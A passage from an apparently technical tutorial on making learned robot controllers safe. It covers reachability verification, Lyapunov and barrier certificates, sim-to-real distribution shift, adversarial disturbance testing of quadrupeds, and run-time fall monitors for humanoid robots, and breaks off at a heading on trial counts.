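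The cart could start anywhere from 0 to 2 m. Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, finds a range for each neuron's output and combines the ranges. The first neuron's output is between 1 and 3 and the second's is between 0 and 1, so the command u is between 1 − 3 + 0 = −2 and 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. The actual commands only range from −1 to 0. The bound is too wide because it combines values that never occur together. For example, the upper limit of 1 is reached only if both neurons output 1, but the first outputs 1 only at x = 0, where the second outputs 0.

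In half a second the cart moves by 0.5u. Adding the ranges for its position and movement gives a new position between −1 and 2.5 m, although the real cart is always between 0 and 1.5 m. The next step starts from the wider range, so the error grows.

| Steps | Real positions | Interval bounds | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 2 m | 0 to 2 m | 0 to 2 m |
| 1 | 0 to 1.5 m | −1 to 2.5 m | 0 to 1.5 m |
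| 2 | 0 to 1 m | −2.25 to 3.75 m | 0 to 1 m |
| 3 | 0 to 0.5 m | −4.13 to 5.63 m | 0 to 0.5 m |

After three steps the cart is within 0.5 m of its target, but the interval bounds can't prove that it is within even 5 m.

Linear bound propagation does better because it bounds each neuron by straight lines in x. When x is between 0 and 2, the first neuron is exactly x + 1, and the second lies between 0 and x/2. The command is therefore between −x and −x/2, and the new position is between 0.5x and 0.75x. The method gets the exact range at this and every other step here, but in a large network many neurons are like the second one, and the gaps between their upper and lower lines add up.

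A verifier can shrink these gaps with branch and bound, which splits the starting range and bounds each piece separately. If it splits the cart's range at 1 m, each neuron follows a single straight line within each piece, so no approximation is needed. In the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially. Marzari and colleagues note that the underlying problem is NP-hard, so no known method is always fast.

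The error also grows in real tools. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) compares two ways of finding the states from which a simulated rover might hit an obstacle: a Hamilton-Jacobi calculation on a grid, and NNV, a tool that encloses the reachable set in a box at each step. The set of states NNV flagged was 1.9 times as large as the grid's when looking 0.5 seconds ahead and 3.2 times as large at 2.5 seconds. Neither method misses a dangerous state, but NNV flags many safe states as possibly dangerous.

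### The 2026 verification competition

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools that verify control systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) performed on 12 benchmarks with neural controllers. In the table, "proved" means at least one tool proved the property for the whole starting set.

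| Benchmark | State variables | Width of starting set | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 20 m for the lead car, 1 m for the other | 5 s | Proved |
| Cart with rotating weight | 4 | 0.02 to 0.1 | 5 or 20 s | Proved for three controllers |
| Simple car | 4 | 0.05 m | 10 s | Proved |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 3, plus the last advice given | 4 ft of altitude | 10 s | 3 cases proved, 5 refuted |
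| Single pendulum | 2 | 10° | 1 s | Proved |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 17° per link | 0.4 or 1 s | One controller proved, one refuted |
| Airplane | 12 | 1 unit in six variables, 0 in the rest | 2 s | Refuted |
| Attitude control | 6 | 0.01 | 3 s | Proved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 0.8 m and 0.8 m/s, no tilt or rotation | 5 s | Proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 36 m and 0.56 m/s | 40 s | Unsolved |
| Robot navigation | 4 | 0.2 m | 6 s | Proved for two controllers |
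| Pole on a cart | 4 | 0.2 m and 11° | 10 s | Proved for a smaller starting set |

A single run that violates a safety property is enough to disprove it. For example, the airplane leaves its permitted region within 0.7 seconds if it starts with every variable at the top of its range. Proving a property takes more work, and how much depends on the tool. CORA proved the quadrotor's property in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and split the starting set into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach succeeded only when the starting ranges were a hundredth as wide.

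In the docking benchmark, simulated runs looked fine, but CORA's bounds grew until they were useless. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the speed limit, which varies nonlinearly with the distance to the other spacecraft. The cart-pole benchmark is difficult because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof has to cover 500 steps. CORA completed the proof with each starting range cut to 40% of its width. Among the tools that also took part in 2025, the list of proved, refuted and unsolved cases hardly changed.

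The quadruped is much harder to verify than any of these. It has 36 state variables: 12 joint angles, 12 joint velocities and 12 numbers for the position and motion of its body. Halving the range of each one once would produce 69 billion boxes. A typical quadruped policy has more than 160,000 parameters, compared with about 9,300 for the quadrotor's network, and all the competition's networks have fewer than 1,000 neurons and at most five hidden layers. A quadruped episode lasts 1,000 steps, twice as many as in the pole benchmark. The quadruped's feet also hit the ground, which happens in none of the benchmarks, so the verifier would have to follow each possible sequence of contacts.

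### Certificates

A certificate avoids following the machine step by step. For stability, it is a Lyapunov function V, which must satisfy three conditions:

- V is zero at the target state.
- V is positive everywhere else.
- V is lower after each step than before it.

For the cart, V = x² works. Within 1 m of the target, each step halves x and so cuts V to a quarter. Further out, each step brings the cart half a metre closer. Checking a single step therefore proves that the cart approaches its target from any starting point, however long the run. If V decreases only in a limited region, the engineer must also prove that the machine can't leave that region.

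For safety, the certificate is a barrier function B. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, list its conditions:

- B ≥ 0 in every starting state.
- B < 0 in every unsafe state.
- Wherever B ≥ 0, the rate of change of B plus α(B) is at least zero, where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

The last condition is essentially the one a barrier filter enforces at run time, but here the trained policy's own action must satisfy it.

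Engineers often use a second neural network as the certificate and train it in a loop, as *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) explains. A learner adjusts the network until the conditions hold at a set of sample states. A verifier then searches the whole region for a state where they fail, often using an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether any real numbers satisfy a set of formulas. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to the samples and adjusts the network again. The certificate is a proof if the verifier establishes that no state in the region violates the conditions.

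For example, suppose the cart's motor is made five times as strong, so that the cart moves by 2.5u each step. The verifier could return x = 0.5, from which the cart overshoots to −0.75 and V rises from 0.25 to 0.56. No certificate can work here, because the cart doesn't settle at its target, so the learner has to change the controller too.

Like the grids behind some safety filters, this search gets exponentially harder as the number of state variables grows. Henzinger and colleagues therefore use a monitor that checks the certificate while the machine runs, and only over the states the machine could reach in the next few moments. If the check fails, the monitor raises a warning early enough for a fallback to take over. They demonstrated this on a simulated satellite rendezvous. The method still needs a fallback that works and reliable bounds on where the machine could go.

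### Enlarging the region a certificate covers

Many certificates cover only a small region around the target. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) enlarges this region by training the controller and certificate together. It uses a theorem by Zubov about the region of attraction, the set of all starting states from which the machine reaches its target. The idea is to add up the machine's distance from the target over its whole future and compress the total into the range from 0 to 1. If the machine never settles, the total is infinite and the result is exactly 1, so values below 1 mark the region of attraction.

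A network that learns this function can also guide the choice of training data. Li and colleagues draw samples from both sides of the estimated boundary and widen the training area as successful runs reach new states. They then remove the remaining counterexamples with a loop like the one Abate describes. For a pole on a cart, the final region filled less than 1% of the training area, so nearly all random samples would have missed it. With random sampling, none of their training runs produced a controller that passed even the weakest check.

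| System | State variables | Region compared with best earlier method | Strongest evidence | Proof time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a strong motor | 2 | 6 times larger | Proof | 4 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 330 times larger | Proof | 21 h |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 150,000 times larger | Search found no counterexample | – |
| Full quadrotor | 12 | No earlier result | A million simulated runs all succeeded | – |

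The largest gain is for a region that nobody has proved safe. The verifier proved that the planar quadrotor never leaves a smaller region once inside it, but the proof took 58 hours and doesn't show that the quadrotor reaches its target. The gain in volume is also less dramatic than it sounds, because a six-dimensional region with 150,000 times the volume is only about seven times wider in each direction.

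Better verifiers have also helped. On the two-variable systems, the team's verifier was about 30 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, an SMT solver that earlier work often used. But the time needed rose from 4 seconds with two variables to 21 hours with four, so faster verification alone probably won't make this method practical for 36 variables.

### Why PPO policies are hard to certify

PPO already trains a critic to predict future reward, so it is tempting to use the critic as a Lyapunov function. Write J for the discounted future cost, where cost measures distance from the target. From one step to the next,

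J(next state) = (J(state) − cost now) / γ

so J falls only if the current cost is more than (1 − γ) times J. With γ = 0.99, a robot that has a cost of 0.1 now and a J of 20 fails this test, and its J rises to 20.1. This happens when a robot is in a mild state that leads to a worse one, which is exactly the sort of state a safety proof has to deal with. The critic is also only an approximation of J.

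Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, build a certificate by adding a learned correction to the critic. The certificate may rise for a few steps, provided that a weighted average of its values over several future steps is lower than its current value. In a one-variable example with an optimal controller, the system is stable for any discount factor above 1/3, but the standard method can prove stability only above 0.81. Averaging over two steps lowers that threshold to 0.62, and using more steps brings it close to 1/3. Long and colleagues report that their method certified reinforcement-learning policies on standard simulated benchmarks.

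PPO's objective also does not reward a network for being easy to analyse. The network's output may change sharply between neighbouring states, which makes the bounds loose. It may also take any value in states that training rarely visited, and a proof has to cover those states too. With exploration noise, a Gaussian policy can produce any command, so proofs usually cover the version that sends the mean action. Walking robots are a further difficulty because they repeat a cycle, while a Lyapunov function of the kind described here proves that a machine settles into one state.

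The competition offers limited evidence about such policies. Many of its controllers learned by imitating a conventional controller. Sasaki and colleagues describe only the docking and navigation controllers as trained by reinforcement learning, and docking is the benchmark that no tool solved.

### Training with verification in mind

The navigation benchmark tests whether training can make a controller easier to verify. One controller was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other on sets of states, as *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes. The set-based algorithm places a small zonotope around each training state, which *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) defines as a centre plus a sum of line segments. It passes the zonotope through the network and penalises a large output set, so the network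 learns to keep its output nearly the same when its input changes slightly.

CORA proved the set-trained controller safe in 2.3 seconds and the ordinary one in 412 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 25 pieces for the set-trained controller and 640 for the ordinary one. JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained controller. The two networks are the same size, but the comparison covers only one task with four state variables.

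For PPO itself, *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a penalty to the advantage:

A + β × min(0, −(rate of change of V + μ))

The network V learns to be a Lyapunov function during training. The method reduces an action's advantage unless V falls at a rate of at least μ, and β sets the size of the penalty. The paper treats a training loss of zero as a sign that V is a valid certificate, but the loss is computed only at recorded states, so a verifier still has to check the states in between.

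*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) builds the verifier into the training loss. The certificate proves contraction, meaning that any two runs get closer together at a guaranteed rate. If one of the runs is a planned flight path, the machine converges to it. The loss uses bounds that hold across a whole region, so a loss of zero proves contraction throughout that region.

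Training and certifying a controller for a simulated quadrotor with 10 state variables took 644 seconds on a desktop computer. The certified region spans 20 m in each direction, speeds of up to 5 m/s along each axis, and roll and pitch of up to 22.5°. The guaranteed convergence rate is modest, since the distance between two runs, measured with the certificate's metric, halves about every seven seconds.

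Much of the gain came from algebra. Interval arithmetic treats each appearance of a variable as a separate unknown, so two ways of writing the same formula can give different bounds. In the paper's example, the contraction condition requires a quantity to be zero or less. The standard expression gives a range of −5.75 to 1.5, which is too wide to prove this, while a rearranged version gives −5 to 0. A theorem about interval matrices also reduced the number of extreme cases in each check from more than 10³⁰ to 1,024.

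The contraction guarantee applies only while the runs and the shortest path between them, under the certificate's metric, stay inside the region. Harapanahalli and colleagues don't prove that the quadrotor stays there, and in simulation some runs left the region before the controller brought them back. They also leave limits on the control inputs to future work.

### Repairing a controller that fails

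When a proof fails, the engineer can retrain the controller, but the new version may fail somewhere else. Blocking the final unsafe action is often too late. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, which uses the failed proof to find an earlier place to intervene.

ReachECO works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and take one fixed action in each. It calculates boxes of reachable states forward in time until one of them could lead to an unsafe state. It then searches for a different action that keeps every possible continuation safe. If no action works, it goes back one step and tries again. A solver combines the changes so that each cell still has exactly one action, and ReachECO recalculates the affected boxes.

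On a cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers and proved that they would never hit a car ahead that drives at constant speed. Average reward also rose, from 2,434 to 3,861. When ReachECO was given the states that make a crash unavoidable, it changed about 8% of the controller, compared with 97% for fine-tuning on the failures until the proof succeeded. Another fine-tuning method, given only the definition of a crash, never produced a controller that was safe in every test.

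Kresse and colleagues also repaired and certified three controllers for the docking task. This doesn't solve the competition benchmark, because the benchmark uses a different type of controller. On a simulated car, 1,000 test runs showed no problem, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. The violation may have been a rare failure that the tests missed, or just a result of the verifier's overestimate. ReachECO fixed it in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, which made the proof possible.

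An engineer can't apply this directly to an ordinary PPO network, whose output varies continuously with the state. The tests also involved only a few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues name larger systems as the most important remaining challenge.

### What a proof covers

A proof holds for one model, one starting set, one property and usually one length of time. The competition's quadrotor proof covers five seconds and assumes the drone starts perfectly level and not rotating, so it doesn't apply to a drone that a gust has already tilted. The property is only that the drone reaches a certain height and stays near it. An engineer can remove the time limit if the reachable set stops growing, as it did in the cruise-control proofs. Confirming that the model is accurate is harder, as the error in the H1 humanoid's mass showed.

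The result of a safety check can depend on how the model represents the controller's timing. In the single-pendulum benchmark, three tools modeled the network as updating its command every 0.05 seconds and proved the property. The immrax tool modeled the same network as reacting continuously and found a run that violates the property.

Most of these proofs also assume that the controller knows the exact state. Lin and colleagues instead let the state estimate be wrong by up to a fixed amount, in the worst possible way at every moment, and calculate which starting states remain safe. In one test, a simulated aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and steers using a neural network that processes camera images. It must stay within 10 m of the centreline for 20 seconds.

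The proof succeeded with error limits that covered 99.68% of the errors in a set of test images. With slightly wider limits that covered 99.7%, the original controller was no longer safe, but Lin and colleagues found other steering settings that were. The controller in this test is a simple formula, which made an exact calculation possible.

They also verified a neural controller for a rover that drives in the dark and whose position estimate becomes less certain the longer its headlights stay off. The calculation showed how long the lights could safely stay off from each state. For a conventional controller on the same task, 10,000 simulated runs from each grid point, with random errors, missed many of the unsafe states that the worst-case calculation found.

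These guarantees apply only when errors stay within the limits. In the taxiing test, about one image in 300 produced an error outside the limits, and the proof does not cover what happens after such an image. The test images came from a flight simulator, and images of a real runway in rain or low sun could produce larger errors more often.

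## Testing behaviour when conditions change

A test result, like a proof, applies only to the conditions it covers, so a fall rate measured on dry concrete describes only dry concrete. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a policy was trained and those in which it runs. The sim-to-real gap is the distribution shift between a simulator and the physical machine.

### What can change

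| Type of shift | Example for the quadruped | Why a test can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | A load on its back, a weak battery | The simulator leaves the effect out |
| Sensing and delay | The tilt estimate is 3° off, or a command arrives late | The error depends on how the robot is moving |
| Terrain and task | Gravel, stairs, a faster speed command | No list of terrains is complete |
| People nearby | Somebody leans on the robot or steps in front of it | People react to the robot, so a new policy changes what they do |
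| Wear | Foot pads lose grip, joints loosen | The robot was new when it passed |

Conditions often change in several ways at once. *SafeFall* (2025), a study of how humanoid robots can fall with less damage, identifies six main causes of failure from hardware experiments and reports that real falls typically combine several causes, such as a foot slipping while commands are delayed.

### How small errors grow

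A shift does extra damage because the policy's actions determine which states it reaches next. Suppose a slippery floor pushes the quadruped 1 mm further off its normal path at every step, and the policy corrects 10% of the total deviation each time. The deviation levels off at 10 mm. If the floor adds 2 mm per step instead, the deviation should level off at 20 mm.

But suppose that training rarely took the robot more than 15 mm off its path, and that beyond this point the policy's commands increase the deviation by 10% per step instead of reducing it. The robot passes 15 mm after 14 steps, and 13 steps later it is more than 10 cm off. Doubling the disturbance from 1 mm has turned a harmless wobble into a likely fall in about half a second, and tests at 1 mm would not have revealed this.

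A general result called the simulation lemma limits how far a policy's expected cost on the real machine can be from its expected cost in the simulator. Suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so the largest possible cost is 100. Suppose also that for every state, the total variation distance α between the simulated and real distributions of the next state is at most 0.01. The standard lemma then limits the difference in cost to

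γα / (1 − γ)² = 99

This permits almost any cost, for the same reason that TRPO's bound is loose: errors compound over the horizon. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the standard proof also overcounts. It lets the simulator misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, even after the total has passed 100%. They derive the exact limit:

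1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − α)) = 49.75

The older bound therefore allows a difference of 99, but no real machine can differ from its simulator by that much under these assumptions. A difference of 49.75 is possible. For example, a robot might never fall in the simulator, while the real one has a 1% chance of falling at each step and, after a fall, incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever. The simulated cost is then 0 and the real cost is 49.75.

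For the quadruped, an unmodelled 1% risk of falling per step would make a fall nearly certain within 1,000 steps. To guarantee that the real fall rate exceeds the simulated one by at most 1 in 1,000, α would have to be about 1 in a million. Nobody can check a simulator of a walking robot that precisely, so engineers rely on training methods and tests that don't need such accuracy.

### Domain randomisation

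Domain randomisation means training over many simulators with varied friction, mass, delay and similar parameters. With a cost limit, the task becomes

maximise the average of J(π) over the simulators, subject to the average of J_C(π) ≤ d

Domain randomization is easy to use with PPO because each of the thousands of simulated robots can have its own physics. It relies on the real robot's physics being close to some setting in the chosen range. If every simulator omits the looseness in a worn joint, varying the friction won't necessarily prepare the policy for it.

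Even when real conditions are within the range, the average can hide a dangerous case. Suppose the quadruped trains equally often on ten floors, falling in 0.9% of episodes on the most slippery one and never on the others. Its average fall rate is 0.09%, which meets the owner's requirement, but an owner with the slippery floor will see about nine falls in 1,000 episodes.

A small error shared by all the simulators can also cause a policy to exceed the cost limit in reality. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two actions. In every simulator, the first action leads to a rewarding but costly state with probability 0.51, and the second with probability 0.50. In reality, the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.51. If the cost limit equals the first action's cost in simulation, training picks that action for its higher reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the action's real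 cost is 51.5, which exceeds the limit of 50.5.

Widening the range of training conditions doesn't always help. As and colleagues varied the throttle strength of a simulated race car, starting with a range of 0.4 to 0.6 and eventually widening it to 0.1 to 0.9. The trained policies exceeded the cost limit in the test simulator at every width.

Training on a wide range of conditions also lowers performance. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) proves a simple version of this. Suppose long strides earn 0.2 more than short ones on a dry floor, short strides earn 0.2 more on ice, and the policy can't tell which floor it is on. If it takes long strides with probability p, it loses 0.2(1 − p) on the dry floor and 0.2p on ice. The larger loss is at least 0.1 for any p, so more training can't bring it below that.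 The same conflict affects safety when the safe action on one floor is unsafe on another.

Han and Feng's remedy is a second network that estimates the type of environment from recent experience. The controller starts cautiously and takes more risk as the estimate improves. This helps only if the robot survives long enough to gather the experience this estimate needs.

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) warn in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* that a very broad range of simulated conditions may include situations that no policy can handle, which makes learning noisier and the final policy worse. It is better to start from measured values, such as the spread of friction across the owner's floors, than from the widest range the simulator accepts.

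### SPiDR: a penalty where simulators disagree

SPiDR keeps domain randomisation but makes the policy avoid states where the simulators disagree. At each training step, several simulators with different parameters (eight were enough in the paper's tests) predict the next state from the same state and action. The algorithm adds up the variances of the predictions, one for each state variable, and charges

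cost + λ × (sum of variances)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. For example, if two simulators predict that the quadruped's body will move at 0.50 and 0.52 m/s, the variance is 0.0001. In the middle of a stumble they might predict 0.2 and 0.8 m/s, for a variance of 0.09, which is 900 times larger. The stumble therefore costs something even if the robot stays up, so the policy can learn from batches without a fall.

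The theory measures simulator error with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Total variation distance would count a foot that lands a millimetre away as a completely different outcome. As and colleagues prove that

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) × average Wasserstein distance

Here L is the most that the expected future cost can change per unit of distance between two states. If the penalty is at least as large as the last term, a policy that meets the penalised limit in simulation also meets the real limit.

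With γ = 0.99 and L = 1, an average error of 0.001 per step could add 0.099 to the cost, 99 times the quadruped's limit. L may also be very large near the point where the robot loses its balance, because a tiny difference there determines whether it falls.

The proof also requires the variance to be a good proxy for the real error. As and colleagues show that it is, up to constants and a leftover term for model mismatch, if the real machine behaves much like the mixture of simulators. In particular, every outcome that can happen in reality must be possible in at least one simulator. This is still the assumption that reality lies inside the range, stated more precisely.

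As and colleagues trained policies in simulation for a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1 quadruped, then tested them on the hardware, with five trials on the car and ten per policy on the Go1. SPiDR's policies met the cost limit on both machines, and a version of SPiDR that used PPO also met it on the Go1. Policies trained with plain domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but far exceeded it on the hardware. On the car, they also earned less reward than SPiDR's because they drove faster and often overshot the target.

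In one simulated test, the test simulator included tyre forces and detailed motor behaviour, which the training simulators left out. SPiDR was the only method tested that stayed within the cost limit, so disagreement between simulators with different values for known parameters can sometimes reveal states that are risky for other reasons. Lowering the cost limit during training is a simpler precaution, but it didn't work on the real car. Even with a training limit of zero, the car exceeded its real limit, partly because the solver couldn't find a policy with no cost.

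These results are limited evidence about falls. The cost on the Go1 counted steps with a joint in the outer 25% of its range, so the experiment shows control of a frequent event that sensors measure well. SPiDR's policies completed every trial without falling, but there were far too few trials to detect a fall rate of 1 in 1,000. As and colleagues also adjusted λ on the real machines, starting high and lowering it until the measured cost came close to the limit. A high enough starting value can make the first run safe, but choosing it requires some idea of how wrong the simulator is.

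### Searching for disturbances that cause a fall

Random tests are poor at finding rare weaknesses. Shi, Zhang and colleagues trained a second policy to make the quadruped ANYmal fall (*Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, 2024). This adversary observed the robot and chose a disturbance at every control step. It lost reward for every step that the robot stayed up, and gained reward when the robot tilted, shook or exceeded its torque limits. The researchers limited the size of the disturbances and made them change smoothly, so that they would resemble errors and forces a robot might meet in the field.

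The researchers first attacked a basic walking controller that had no camera or terrain sensor, using pushes of up to 100 N along each horizontal axis. Four standard tests with random pushes caused no falls in 1,000 trials. The adversary, limited to the same maximum force, made the robot fall every time.

People found the weakness hard to exploit too. Of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics, each given five minutes with a joystick, only three made the simulated robot fall. Their attacks took between 4 and 11.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds for the adversary.

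The second target was a much stronger controller, which a winning team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robot competition in tunnels and caves. The adversary could change the velocity command by up to 0.5 m/s, add up to 3° of error to the robot's estimate of its orientation, and push on its feet with up to 15 N. Within these limits, no single type of attack was enough to cause a fall, but any two together were.

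Shi and colleagues then replayed the command and orientation attack on a real ANYmal. They left out the forces, which they couldn't reproduce accurately. With orientation errors of up to 3°, the robot lost its balance, and the researchers stopped the test just before it hit the ground. With errors of up to 2°, it stayed upright, as it had in simulation. A motion-capture system showed that the robot's ordinary estimation errors reached almost 3° on a flat indoor floor. Errors that large don't usually cause a fall, because they would also have to occur at the right moments and coincide with bad commands.

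Finally, the researchers retrained the controller in simulation, with a 5% chance of facing the adversary instead of random disturbances. New adversaries could no longer make it fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5°, and the real robot also withstood the attacks while an operator pushed it. Its average torque and speed tracking hardly changed.

The retrained controller may still have weaknesses. Earlier in the study, the researchers retrained the basic controller against pushes in one direction, and a new adversary then made it fall, mostly with pushes in the opposite direction. A search may also fail because the adversary didn't learn well. When Shi and colleagues rewarded an adversary only for lowering the controller's reward, the adversary made the robot walk badly but didn't make it fall.

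Domain randomisation didn't prevent these failures either. A controller trained with random pushes of up to 100 N withstood larger attacks than one trained without pushes, but an adversary limited to the same force still made it fall.

### Later searches on arms, aircraft and humanoids

In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) search for small changes in an object's shape that make a robot arm fail. They use a vision-language model to suggest points on the object to move, and a program to generate slightly deformed versions. They test the unchanged policy on each version in simulation, then start the next round from the versions with the lowest success rates. The search doesn't require access to the policy's internals.

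On a real robot arm, the shapes found this way cut the policy's success rate from 90% to as low as 22.5%. Fine-tuning with PPO on one of these shapes restored success on it to as much as 90% and preserved performance on the original object. However, each round of fine-tuning repairs the policy for a shape the search has already found, and the next search may find another shape that causes failures.

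*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) tests a learned controller in 1,000 simulated trials with random changes to the flight model and 1,000 with adversarial changes. The controller's average distance from its path was 2.29 m with random changes and 2.77 m with adversarial ones, and its maximum error averaged 6.50 m and 8.02 m respectively. The adversarial changes increased these errors by only about a fifth, whereas the basic ANYmal controller went from no falls to a fall every time. *Keep on Going* (2025) applies adversarial training to humanoid motion skills.

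### A test plan

Testing should start with a list of what can change and how much, taken from measurements where possible. For the quadruped, this might include friction, payload, motor strength, tilt error, command delay and pushes. The engineer then varies one factor at a time, continuing past the expected range until the robot starts to fall. This shows which factors matter and makes each failure easy to explain.

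ANYmal's stronger controller withstood every disturbance that came alone, so the next step is to test disturbances in combination. Six factors give 15 pairs and 20 groups of three. With five levels of each factor, testing all the pairs takes 375 settings and testing every combination of all six takes 15,625, so pairs are a practical place to start. *SafeFall* generated 81,920 simulated trajectories by combining one to three factors at a time, according to how often they occurred together in practice.

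The last stage in simulation is a search for the worst case, with an adversary limited to the measured ranges. The engineer should repeat the search several times with different random seeds and rewards, since a single search tends to settle on one kind of failure. The engineer can then replay the worst sequences on the real robot, secured in a harness, starting at a fraction of their full size.

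The engineer should record the safety margin as well as the success rate at every stage. Two controllers may pass every trial with a tilt error of 2°, although one would let the robot fall at 2.5° and the other only at 6°. The first is unsafe if the real error sometimes reaches 3°. Useful measures are the smallest disturbance that causes a fall, the largest tilt in each successful run, and how close the joints came to their limits.

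Curcio and colleagues define the margin as a region of starting states. Their method trains a policy on a small region, checks it by simulating random starts and disturbances, adds any failures to the training set, and enlarges the region. A check with no failures gives a statistical upper limit on the probability of failure for starts and disturbances drawn in the same way. For a simulated quadrotor, the final region had 224 times the volume of one certified by standard control theory. They also compared early and late policies on a real quadrotor and a real cart with a pole, and concluded that the larger region was essential for successful transfer.

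A worst-case search can show that a dangerous sequence exists but not how often it will occur, so the fall rate should be estimated from random tests, without counting the failures that the search finds. After any retraining, the engineer should repeat the earlier tests and also run a fresh search, because the old adversary was developed against the earlier policy and may miss new weaknesses.

### Detecting unfamiliar states at run time

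No test plan covers every condition, so the robot also needs a monitor that can hand control to a fallback. The monitor should check for states from which the fallback probably can't save the robot, and for states so unfamiliar that the monitor's prediction is unreliable.

Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, built a monitor for the Unitree G1 humanoid that checks whether the robot can recover its balance and whether its state is unfamiliar. One network predicts how close the robot will get to standing still and upright within three seconds if a balancing policy takes over. A second network learns to copy these predictions, but its output includes a fixed random function that it must learn to cancel out. It learns this only where it has data, so a large gap between the two networks' outputs signals an unfamiliar state.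 The balancing policy takes over if the robot is predicted to remain too far from standing still and upright, or if the gap is too large.

Training a monitor only on ordinary walking would give it little information about near-falls. Feng and colleagues therefore trained an explorer to push the simulated robot into unfamiliar states that were not clearly hopeless, then recorded whether the balancing policy recovered. After 30 rounds, the monitor recognised 89% of the recoverable states in a set of hard pushes, up from 67% at the start.

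The monitor was tested in 4,096 simulated trials per setting. The healthy policy walked normally, and the degraded one had severe sensor noise and blackouts.

| Walking policy | Longest push | Falls without monitor | Falls with monitor | Trials with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Healthy | 0.10 s | 0.6% | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| Healthy | 0.30 s | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
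| Degraded | None | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% |
| Degraded | 0.30 s | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% |

The monitor raised no false alarms in undisturbed walking with the healthy policy. An earlier type of monitor raised an alarm in more than 86% of harmless cases. With pushes of up to 0.10 s, however, alarms were more than four times as common as falls were without the monitor, so about three in four alarms were probably unnecessary. The degraded policy set off an alarm in nearly every trial, although about two thirds of its undisturbed trials would have ended without a fall.

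Under the hardest pushes, the monitor's confident fall predictions came an average of 0.58 seconds before the robot's torso hit the ground. That may be enough time to protect the robot or warn somebody, but fall rates with the monitor on are still far above the quadruped owner's limit. Feng and colleagues demonstrated the monitor on a real G1 but did not report failure rates, and they state that its outputs are not calibrated.

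A false alarm from this monitor interrupts the task, because the robot stops and balances, whereas in other designs it can cause the fall. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when a G1 humanoid receives an emergency-stop command. Two networks estimate whether the robot can still stop upright. If both estimates show high confidence that it can for five consecutive readings, a stopping policy takes over. Otherwise the motors only resist movement, and the robot sinks to the ground.

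In 16,161 simulated stops similar to the training data, the stopping policy alone would have failed 797 times. The monitor wrongly approved 31 of those 797 stops, or 3.9%. Long and colleagues call these errors false positives, but they are missed dangers, not false alarms. The monitor also rejected 1,491 stops that the robot could have made safely, about 10% of the safe ones. These false alarms made up two out of three rejections, and each would have put a robot on the floor unnecessarily.

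Distribution shift can also make a monitor less reliable. When Long and colleagues started the robot in postures from a large set of human movements not used in training, their combined classifier approved 18.5% of the stops that failed. Withholding arm-joint data from the networks reduced such errors, apparently because the networks had learned links between arm position and falling that held only in the training data.

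In tests on the real G1, the three movements with the lowest predicted danger each led to between one and three failures in 30 stops, and the most dangerous one led to 28. The ranking is useful, but the researchers hadn't recorded the robot's posture, so they inferred the failures from the monitor's readings. An independent record of each fall would have been better evidence.

False-alarm rates are hard to compare unless the unit is clear. Long and colleagues cite a rate below 0.1% for *SafeFall*'s predictor, with more than 0.4 seconds of warning. A rate of 0.1% per reading would mean about one false alarm in each of the quadruped's 20-second episodes. At 0.1% per episode, false alarms would be as common as the falls the owner will accept, so even if a monitor detected every fall, half of its alarms would be false.

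## Deciding from trial data whether a policy may run

Before the quadruped goes into service, its owner wants evidence that it falls in fewer than 1 in 1,000 episodes. The most direct way to get that evidence is to run the finished policy under realistic conditions and count the falls.

### How many episodes without a fall are enough

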